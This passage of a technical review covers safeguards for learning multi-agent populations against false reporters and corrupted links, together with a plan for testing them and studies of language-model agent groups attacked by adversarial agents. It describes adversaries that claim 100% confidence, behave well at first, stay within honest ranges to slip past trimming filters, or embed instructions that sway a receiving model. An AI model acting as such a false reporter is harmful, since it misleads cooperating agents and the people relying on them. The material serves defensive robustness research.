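The last column adds up the error probabilities of all the pairs. Guo and colleagues claim that the time until every classification is correct depends only on the pair with the weakest signal, not on the number of players. This is too optimistic, because their proof assumes that the slowest pair is known in advance. With more pairs, one of them is more likely to take unusually long. But the effect is modest, since the number of observations needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of pairs.

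If the signal is uninformative, E is zero and the bound stays at 100% however long the agents wait. Each running total then wanders at random, so agents never stop excluding honest neighbours and readmitting malicious ones. A misleading signal is worse, because if a malicious agent can make its trust values average 0.6, its neighbours become more certain of its honesty with every message.

Wrong classifications also delay learning because of how the agents estimate the population's total. In these games, each player's cost depends on its own action and a total over all players, such as the electricity that all vehicles draw from the grid. Excluding a malicious player stops its future messages but doesn't remove what it has already added to the others' estimates. Guo and colleagues therefore have everyone start again. An agent that reclassifies a neighbour sets a counter to the total number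 of players and passes it on. Every agent that receives the counter returns to its starting values until the countdown ends. With 100 players, one reclassification takes up 100 iterations, and an uninformative signal could make the population restart repeatedly.

This method tolerates any number of false reporters, even a majority, as long as the honest players can all reach each other through honest players. Once the classifications are correct, the honest players approach the Nash equilibrium of the game among themselves. They reach it exactly if their steps shrink at a suitable rate, and get close to it with constant steps.

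The simulation had eight honest vehicles that chose how much electricity to buy, plus two malicious players. One vehicle first excluded a malicious player at iteration 3, but readmitted it twice before excluding it for good at iteration 20. Other vehicles briefly excluded honest players. Nothing changed after iteration 20, so the countdown would have ended around iteration 30. Over 2,000 runs, the average error became small. But the trust values came from a random number generator with suitable averages, so the simulation tests the algorithm and not whether real radios can supply such values.

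The theory also assumes that a malicious player's trust values keep the same average over time. An attacker could break this assumption by behaving well at first. If its trust values average 0.6 for 1,000 messages and 0.4 afterwards, its neighbours will go on trusting it for about 1,000 more. Guo and colleagues leave adaptive attackers for future work. A radio signal can also expose only some false reporters. It can reveal an intruder who poses as several robots, but not a genuine robot with a broken sensor, so a designer has to make sure that the signal detects the kind of false reporter the population is likely to face.

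### When only the links are unreliable

If every agent is honest but an attacker can alter messages on the way, agents can check a message by comparing copies. In their Q-learning paper, Lee and Panagou let neighbours relay what they have heard, so that each value reaches a receiver by several routes. After each action, the agents do the following:

1. Each agent sends its current value estimate to its neighbours, labelled with its identity number.
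2. It discards any message that carries its own number, and any whose number appears more than once.
3. It relays the remaining messages to its neighbours.
4. For every other agent, it counts the matching copies it has received and accepts a value that appears at least 3F + 1 times.
5. It averages the accepted values with its own, without trimming, and learns from its latest cost.

Here F is the number of links the attacker can corrupt in each of the two rounds of messages. In the first round, each corrupted link can mislead the agents at both ends, so up to 2F agents hold a false copy of a value. If they all relay it to the same receiver and the attacker alters F more copies in the second round, the receiver gets 3F false copies. A value with 3F + 1 matching copies must therefore be true.

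Two agents need at least 6F + 1 short routes between them to be sure of receiving that many true copies, because the attack can spoil 3F routes. A short route is either a direct link or a path through one shared neighbour. The network must therefore be (6F + 1, 0)-redundant. This means that any two agents have either at least 6F + 1 short routes between them or none, and that the pairs with enough routes connect the whole population. In general, (r, r′)-redundancy requires every pair to have at least r short routes or at most r′. The gap between r and r′ ensures that if one agent accepts another's values, the other accepts its values too. Averaging then preserves the overall mean, unlike trimming.

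Under this condition, the false messages do not affect what the agents learn. Lee and Panagou prove that every agent's estimates converge to the optimal values with probability one, and that the agents learn exactly as if they were running the undefended algorithm on a safe network in which each pair of agents with enough short routes has a direct link.

One test compared relays with trimming, using ten robots that had to choose the best pair for each of six tasks. In each round, the attacker corrupted one random link and inserted a value of 10,000, while the robots' estimates started between 0 and 50. The robots learned the best pair for all six tasks with relays, but chose a worse pair for four of the tasks with trimming, although the network was robust enough for trimming with F = 1.

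Lee and Panagou adapt the method to actor-critic learning in their other 2026 paper, where two agents need as few as 2F + 1 short routes and F + 1 matching copies. These numbers are lower mainly because F now limits the total number of corrupted messages across both rounds, so at most F false copies can reach a receiver, compared with 3F in the original method. In both versions, the agents need 2c + 1 routes and c + 1 matching copies if c false copies can arrive. A designer choosing between them should work out c for the expected attack rather than compare the values of F.

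The actor-critic proof shows that, with linear estimates, the agents' estimates and policies converge as they would without an attack. The simulation used neural networks and the circle-formation task in which one corrupted link lowered the undefended agents' rewards. With relays, the ten agents' rewards matched those without an attack, whether one or two messages were corrupted per step. Two methods based on trimming settled at visibly lower rewards.

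These results are consistent with the proof that no algorithm can recover the correct estimates when some agents are Byzantine. A Byzantine agent can lie about its own estimates, and every receiver accepts the lie because all the copies match. Receivers can outvote a dishonest agent by counting copies only when that agent alters what it relays.

In both papers, the designer builds a suitable network by choosing r core agents, linking them to each other, and linking every other agent to all of them. For 100 agents and F = 1, the Q-learning version needs seven core agents and 672 of the 4,950 possible links, while the actor-critic version needs three core agents and 294 links. The designer can also test an existing network by counting the short routes between every two agents, which takes time at most proportional to the cube of the number of agents.

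The amount of data to relay is a bigger obstacle. An agent with 99 neighbours may have to relay 99 values to each of them, or 9,801 numbers after every action. In the actor-critic version, each message contains whole sets of parameters. A critic of the size used in the simulation has about 1,900 parameters, so one core agent among ten relays about 150,000 numbers each time, not counting the parameters of its estimate of the team's reward. If the agents can sign their messages digitally, receivers can detect altered messages without comparing copies, and need relays only to replace messages that the attacker blocks. Signatures require a secure way to distribute keys and, like relays, don't protect against an agent that signs a false estimate.

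### When nobody knows how many false reporters there are

Most filters need a value for F, but an operator rarely knows the true number. *Decentralized online stochastic generalized Nash Equilibrium seeking for multi-cluster games* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that know an upper limit on the number of Byzantine agents in each cluster, but not the exact number or their identities. The method therefore still needs a value for F, but a safe maximum is enough.

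In a multi-cluster game, agents cooperate within their cluster and compete with other clusters, as delivery robots would if several companies shared a city. The costs change over time, and an agent learns its cost only after it has acted. Honest agents trim the values they receive, keep a running estimate of averages, and use variance reduction to make their noisy cost estimates more accurate. Their goal covers only the honest members' costs, but these still depend on what the Byzantine agents do.

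Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the honest agents' expected regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Regret is the total extra loss compared with the equilibrium in each round, so the average extra loss per round shrinks towards zero. If regret grew with the square root of the number of rounds, the average after 10,000 rounds would be a tenth of the average after 100. Total violations of shared limits, such as the capacity of a road, also grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

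A safe maximum for the number of Byzantine robots requires many links. Suppose there are five companies, each with at most two Byzantine robots. An honest robot needs at least 5 neighbours within its company and 21 in the whole network, because the five maximums add up to ten. Even if only one robot in the network is Byzantine, each honest robot may discard 20 of the 21 values it receives, nearly all of them true.

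An operator who knows only roughly what share of agents is false can still calculate a suitable F, the maximum number of false neighbours to allow for. Suppose 5% of a population is false and each agent has 20 random neighbours. An agent has one false neighbour on average, but 26% of agents have more than one, so F = 1 is too low for them. F = 3 is too low for 1.6% of agents and F = 5 for 0.03%, so with F = 5 even one such agent is unlikely in a population of 100. These figures assume that false reporters are scattered independently, and they are too low if one fault or one attacker tends to affect several neighbouring agents.

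Trials and trust signals can be used without a value for F, which makes them attractive if F could be any number. Range checks can too, but the damage they allow still depends on F.

### When the agents are language models

Language-model agents often attach a confidence to their answers, such as "I am 90% sure". This is a reported score like any other, so a false reporter can always claim 100%. The receiver can instead read each answer and the reasons given for it, estimate how likely the answer is to be right, and weight the answer by that estimate.

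Suppose two honest agents each report the right answer with 60% confidence, and three false ones each report the same wrong answer with 100% confidence. If the receiver adds up the reported confidences, the wrong answer wins by 3 to 1.2. If the receiver instead weights each report by how confident it is itself in that answer, say 70% for the right answer and 20% for the wrong one, the right answer wins by 1.4 to 0.6, although most of the senders are false. With this weighting, m honest agents outweigh f false ones if m times the receiver's confidence in the right answer is greater than f times its confidence in the wrong one.

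The number of false reporters a receiver can withstand therefore depends on how well it recognises a wrong answer. If the false agents argue well enough to raise the receiver's confidence in their answer to 50%, their answer wins by 1.5 to 1.4. A receiver that runs the same model as the senders may share their mistakes, and a false message may contain instructions that change how the receiver judges it. Each message also requires an extra call to the model.

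This safeguard doesn't work for a convention, because no name in the naming game is more correct than another. The receiver can judge only how popular a name is, and it does that best by relying on its own encounters.

### Comparing the safeguards

Designers can combine safeguards that check different things, but one safeguard can change what another's guarantee requires. Relays, for example, let an agent accept values from agents two links away, so on a network with a core that links to everyone, each agent accepts values from the whole population. If the designer then adds trimming, F has to cover every false reporter in the network instead of only those among an agent's direct neighbours.

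| Safeguard | What the agent checks | False reporters it withstands | Main assumption | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range check | Whether a number is possible | Any number, but each can claim the maximum | The designer knows the true range | Almost none |
| Trial before adoption | What a policy really earns | Any number, if agents skip senders that have failed | Senders keep the same identity | About 19% more steps in the meeting game |
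| More random adoption | Nothing | Influence roughly proportional to their number | Claims have a maximum | Good policies spread more slowly |
| Observation network | The actions of visible agents | D among each honest agent's neighbours | False reporters lie but act in their own interest | Sensors, and 2D + 1 eyewitnesses for each agent |
| Trust signals | Physical evidence about the sender | Any number, if honest agents stay connected | The signal is informative and its average stays constant | Many observations, and a restart after each reclassification |
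| Two-hop relays | Whether copies match | No false agents, only F corrupted links or messages | Every agent is honest | Up to the square of the number of neighbours in messages |
| Trimming with a safe maximum | Whether a value is extreme | Any number up to the maximum | The maximum is correct | Many links, and the loss of true values |
| Receiver's own confidence | Whether an answer is plausible | Depends on how well the receiver recognises wrong answers | The receiver doesn't share the senders' mistakes | One model call per message |

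## Testing a learning population with planted false reporters

Most safeguards depend on conditions that a real population may not meet, such as a correct value for F. A designer can find out how much this matters by planting false reporters in a simulated copy of the population and counting how many it takes to change the outcome. The count depends on what the false reporters are allowed to do and which changes in the outcome are considered important, so the designer should decide both before the first run.

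### A plan for 250 agents

Suppose that 250 agents play the meeting game on the 8×8 grid for 200 iterations, with the copying rule and the shortest broadcast range that Benjamin and Abate use. The south-west corner again gives half the reward, and agents reject any score above 10. A test could then go as follows:

1. Decide what counts as a failure, and run the population 200 times without false reporters. Here a run fails if the honest agents' average reward at the end is below 0.75, halfway between the 1 they can earn in a good corner and the 0.5 they can earn in the south-west. Suppose that 5% of these clean runs fail, and that the designer would not accept 20%.
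2. Fix what the false reporters may send. They could promote the south-west with a score of 10, promote it with a score just above the best one they have heard, switch corners in every iteration, or send random policies with random scores.
3. Raise their number from one, for example to 2, 3, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64.
4. Vary their position (scattered, together in the middle, or together in a corner) and their timing (the whole run, the first 50 iterations, or the last 50).
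5. Repeat every combination 50 times with different random seeds.
6. Report the smallest number that pushes the failure rate past the limit with any message, position and timing.

Position matters because, at this range, a false reporter reaches nine squares from the middle of the grid but only four from a corner, or about 35 agents versus 16 while the population is evenly spread. Timing also matters, because the rising temperature makes copying nearly random by the end.

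A designer can also use a learning algorithm to search for the agent and the moment at which a fault would do the most harm. Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, train a "Switcher" that chooses which agent malfunctions and when, while a separate adversary controls the faulty agent's actions. They use it to train more robust teams, and the faults are bad actions rather than false messages, but the same kind of search would suit a test with planted false reporters.

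Tests should start with a single false reporter, because adding more does not always do more harm. In *Learning to Contest* (2026), up to four of six agents stopped cooperating and learned to exploit the rest. A lone free-rider was the hardest to withstand, because groups of two or more left less cooperation to exploit.

The test also needs control runs, in which the same number of agents act as the false reporters do but send no reports. False reporters that stay away from the good corners lower everyone's reward even if nobody believes them. With 64 of them, the 186 honest agents can earn at most 186/250, or 0.744, so every run fails. The difference between the original and control runs is the effect of the false reports.

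Some runs should continue after the false reports stop, to see whether the population recovers. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) measure performance during a disturbance separately from recovery after it. In 82,620 experiments with simulated robot hands, drones, traffic and power grids, they found that success against one disturbance did not carry over to others. Policies that withstood noise in all agents' actions could fail when a single agent's observations were noisy. They did not test false messages, but their result suggests testing several kinds of false report.

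### How many runs each combination needs

With 50 runs, a simple rule separates a failure rate of 5% from one of 20%: reject the combination if six or more runs fail. If the true rate is p, the chance of at most five failures is

P(X ≤ 5) = Σₖ C(50, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 5,

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of 50. This gives 96.2% for p = 0.05 and 4.8% for p = 0.2, so the rule is wrong less than 5% of the time in either case. Fewer runs give much less reliable answers:

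| Runs | Reject if at least this many fail | Chance of rejecting a true rate of 5% | Chance of accepting a true rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 8.6% | 37.6% |
| 25 | 3 | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| 50 | 6 | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 11 | 1.1% | 0.6% |

Benjamin and Abate used ten seeds per setting, which is enough to show large differences in average performance but not to measure how often an uncommon failure happens. Each run has 250 agents but counts as only one observation, because the agents influence each other and usually reach the same outcome.

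The plan covers 8 numbers of false reporters, 4 messages, 3 positions and 3 timings. That makes 288 combinations, or 14,400 runs at 50 runs each. Even if the false reports had no effect, about 11 combinations would have six or more failures by chance. The designer should therefore run each rejected combination another 50 times with new seeds. On average, fewer than one combination would then be rejected both times by chance.

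Testers can reduce the total number of runs by running every combination ten times and giving the full 50 new runs only to those that look worst. This could miss a bad combination, because one with a true failure rate of 20% has an 11% chance of showing no failures in its first ten runs.

The final report should give the number of failures as well as the verdict. If two false reporters in the middle of the grid cause 12 failures in 50 runs, the measured rate is 24%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 37%. If none of the 50 runs fails, the true rate could still be almost 6%. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure.

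### What each measure can hide

The next table compares the average reward with three other measures for four possible outcomes. It assumes that the population would have gathered in the north-east without false reporters. Distance is the share of agents that would have to move to restore the north-east outcome. Disagreement is the average difference, on a scale from 0 to 2, between each agent's policy and that of agent 1, which is in the north-east.

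| Where the agents end | Distance from clean outcome | Average reward | Exploitability | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in the north-east | 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All in the north-west | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All in the south-west | 100% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 in the north-east, 100 in the south-west | 40% | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.8 |

Distance from the clean outcome is the same whether a change of corner is harmless or lowers earnings. It can also be 100% between two clean runs, since chance decides which good corner wins. The designer should compare how often each corner wins over many runs, with and without false reporters. If the north-west corner wins a third of the clean runs but 90% of the runs in which false reporters promote it, the false reporters are choosing the outcome, even though nobody earns less.

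Average reward shows the move to the south-west but can miss harm to a few agents. If 240 agents gather in a good corner while ten others wander, earning −1, the average is still 0.88, so the run passes. Rewards can also change for reasons unrelated to learning. When Benjamin and Abate added 200 agents to the gathering game, the lone learners' return rose only because they had more agents to stand near.

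Exploitability is zero for the captured population in the south-west, but it can also be low before agents have learned anything. In the gathering game, an agent's reward is the logarithm of the share of the population in its square. When agents are spread evenly over the 64 squares, an agent gains nothing by moving. Once half have gathered in one square, an agent that joins them earns about 2.1 more per step than the average agent, and when all have gathered, the gain is zero again. Exploitability rises and then falls even when learning goes well, so a low value early on may mean that no agents have learned to gather.

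In practice it is also an estimate. Benjamin and Abate freeze the policies of all agents but one, let that agent learn for 40 more iterations, and compare its best return with the others' average. If the agent learns too slowly to find a better policy, the estimate is too low.

Disagreement between policies usually falls as a population learns, but it falls in the same way when false reporters take control. The measure can also be high when agents don't disagree in practice, because it uses the square where two policies differ most. Two agents standing in the same corner can have the maximum disagreement of 2 because they would act differently in a square that neither visits. The average also depends on which agent is chosen as agent 1. If 249 agents share a policy and the other agent's policy is completely different, the average is 0.008 when agent 1 belongs to the majority and 1.99 when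 it is the exception. The designer should therefore leave false reporters out of this measure and compare honest agents with each other.

### Groups that agree on a direction

Benjamin and Abate warn that false broadcasts could poison an equilibrium, citing a simulation of animals or robots that try to move in the same direction. In that study, Agrawal, Jhawar and colleagues (2024), *Impact of Individual Defection on Collective Motion*, every agent has a certain probability of ignoring the rules of movement at each step. An agent that ignores them keeps its old direction, and its neighbours still see its true direction, so no agent makes a false report.

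The effect depends heavily on which rule agents ignore. In one model, agents avoid those very close to them, align with those at medium range and approach those further away. Agrawal and colleagues ran each setting 100 times. When agents ignored only the alignment rule, groups of 20 no longer aligned reliably once the probability of ignoring it exceeded 0.7, and groups of 50 once it exceeded 0.3. Ignoring only the avoidance rule sped up alignment and did not prevent it at any probability. When agents in groups of 50 ignored all three rules 30% of the time, the average time to align fell from 5.5 to 3.5 seconds.

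Every agent goes back to following the rules, so these figures don't show how many false reporters the group can tolerate. The study also gives times and energy use only for settings in which at least 80% of the runs ended in alignment, so those results leave out the settings where the group failed most often.

Agents that never align do far more damage. *How many dissenters does it take to disorder a flock?* (Yllanes, Leoni and Marchetti, 2017) describes simulations of particles that align with the movement around them, except for a few dissenters that don't. Making about 1% of the particles dissenters was enough to break up a flock. The estimated threshold for very large flocks was 0.4%, based on a comparison of three system sizes, the largest with about 20,000 particles. Tests on a small population can therefore overstate the share of dissenters that a larger one tolerates.

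The particles in this model only push each other apart. Yllanes and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work on flocks held together by attraction, where the threshold was around 50%. With weaker attraction, those flocks could expel the dissenters and regroup. Changing how agents respond to each other can thus move the threshold a hundredfold.

### Language models that only have to agree

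Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of language models to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. Each honest agent started with a random number and had no reason to prefer any number. In every round, the agents proposed numbers, explained their choices and voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if at least two thirds voted to stop within 50 rounds and all the honest agents then held the same number, one that an honest agent had started with.

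Only 41.6% of 600 runs with no adversaries succeeded. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Merely telling the agents that adversaries might be present reduced the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. A test must therefore begin with runs without adversaries, because otherwise adversaries might be blamed for failures that happen anyway.

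The researchers then added one to four adversaries to eight honest agents. Groups succeeded less often, mostly because they ran out of time, and seldom settled on an invalid number. Two features of the test favoured timeouts. The adversaries had instructions to prevent agreement, so they met their goal when a group ran out of time. And with four adversaries, stopping took eight of the twelve votes, so if the adversaries refused to stop, a single undecided honest agent could keep the group going until the deadline.

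The definition of success would also count a run as a valid agreement if an adversary steered everyone to the highest number that an honest agent had started with. The test therefore shows that false reporters can prevent agreement, but it can't show how easily they could choose the number agreed on.

Trimming extreme proposals fixes much of the problem in a similar game. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested 15 honest agents with a growing number of adversaries, all running a small Llama model. An algorithm can guarantee agreement with up to seven adversaries present, but the honest agents often failed to reach it when there were only two. When a filter removed the most extreme proposals before the agents saw them, nearly all runs ended in agreement, even when the filter was set for six adversaries and there were fewer.

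Many of these comparisons used only ten runs. With two adversaries and no filter, groups agreed in 40% of runs when limited to 10 rounds, 70% with 20 rounds and 20% with 30. Anand and Pappas attribute such swings to the small number of runs. Both studies also used small models, so stronger models may agree more reliably.

### Language models that can check an answer

Tolerance seems much higher in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which reports that networks of seven language models could withstand six malicious ones. On school mathematics problems, the groups still gave the right answer 70% to 90% of the time, depending on the network.

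But the "malicious" agents were a weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo, alongside one GPT-4o-mini. In the published prompts, both models are instructed to solve the problem, and neither is instructed to deceive. In the fully connected network, 62.9% of the agents' first answers were correct. Even if the stronger model was always right, the six weaker agents must have been right at least 57% of the time. The test therefore measured how well a group copes with weaker members. It also used only ten problems, which Zheng and colleagues chose because the stronger model tended to solve them and the weaker one did not.

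In a harder case from the same study, six of the seven models gave wrong first answers to all ten problems. All the agents in a fully connected network still ended with the right answer. They relied on a confidence measure computed from each model's internal activity, not on what the model reported. A false reporter that controls its own messages could send false measurements, so the method requires trusted access to every agent.

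Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested the version that relies on reported confidence. One of seven agents sent a weak model's answers and always claimed 100% confidence. On 30 commonsense questions, the agents' average accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3% when all agents could communicate with each other, and to 37.1% in a sparser network. When receivers scored the answers instead of relying on reported confidence, accuracy in the fully connected network stayed at 69.5%.

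The problem remains with stronger models. Four GPT-5.6-sol agents solved every problem in a mathematics competition on their own. With three adversaries in the group, their accuracy fell to 10% when they relied on reported confidence, but only to 93% when they scored the answers themselves.

In a separate test with a weaker model, raising the number of adversaries from one to three did not steadily increase the damage. But each new adversary replaced a weak honest agent, so the effect of the number of adversaries alone is unclear. Lee and colleagues also tried only one kind of adversary.

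In *Agent Q-Mix* (2026), deliberately wrong answers from one agent in three did limited damage. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions from many subjects fell by 2.9 to 10 percentage points, depending on how the agents communicated. These percentages fit a test of 70 questions, which would make the smallest drop only two questions and the largest seven.

Checkable tasks allow so much more tolerance because a receiver that relies on its own confidence can give a right answer more weight than a wrong one. If each right answer counts R times as much as each wrong one, and all the false reporters send the same wrong answer, the right answer wins as long as the share of false reporters is below

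R/(R + 1).

The limit is 50% when R is 1 and 90% when R is 9. Withstanding six false reporters out of seven requires R to be greater than 6. Honest mistakes are easier to withstand than false reports, because weak models often make different mistakes, which splits their votes among several wrong answers.

When only agreement matters, no answer is right in itself, so R is 1, and the limit can be even lower than one half, as in the naming game. A false policy in the meeting game can also become a good one if enough agents adopt it, which cannot happen with a wrong sum.

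### What a simulation cannot establish

One failed run with five false reporters is enough to show that five can be too many, but even a thousand successful runs show only that the false reporters' tested strategies rarely cause failure. Simulations can therefore lower an estimate of how many false reporters a population tolerates, but guaranteeing a number requires a proof, and the guarantee holds only under the proof's assumptions.

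The filter that Anand and Pappas tested continued to work with more than seven adversaries, although in theory some adversary can then defeat any algorithm. Their adversaries had no information about the filter and pushed towards the ends of the range, where it removes values. As Anand and Pappas point out, an adversary that stayed within the range of honest proposals could have evaded it. To test a safeguard fairly, researchers should tell the false reporters which one they face and let them adapt to it. In *Learning to Contest*, agents that trained against an adapting opponent were harder to exploit than those that trained against a fixed one.

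A simulation can also leave out conditions that matter in real use, such as delayed messages or a fault that affects many agents at once. Benjamin and Abate describe their experiments as relatively small toy examples that lack the complexity of real applications.

None of the tests above used a deployed system. Li and colleagues' environments come closest because they model real robots or use real traffic and power-grid data, but they are still simulations. These studies therefore do not document a case where false reports shifted the equilibrium of a deployed population by a measured amount, although such cases may exist. To measure a shift, an operator would need records of what the agents reported, what they did and how much their behaviour varied before the false reports began.
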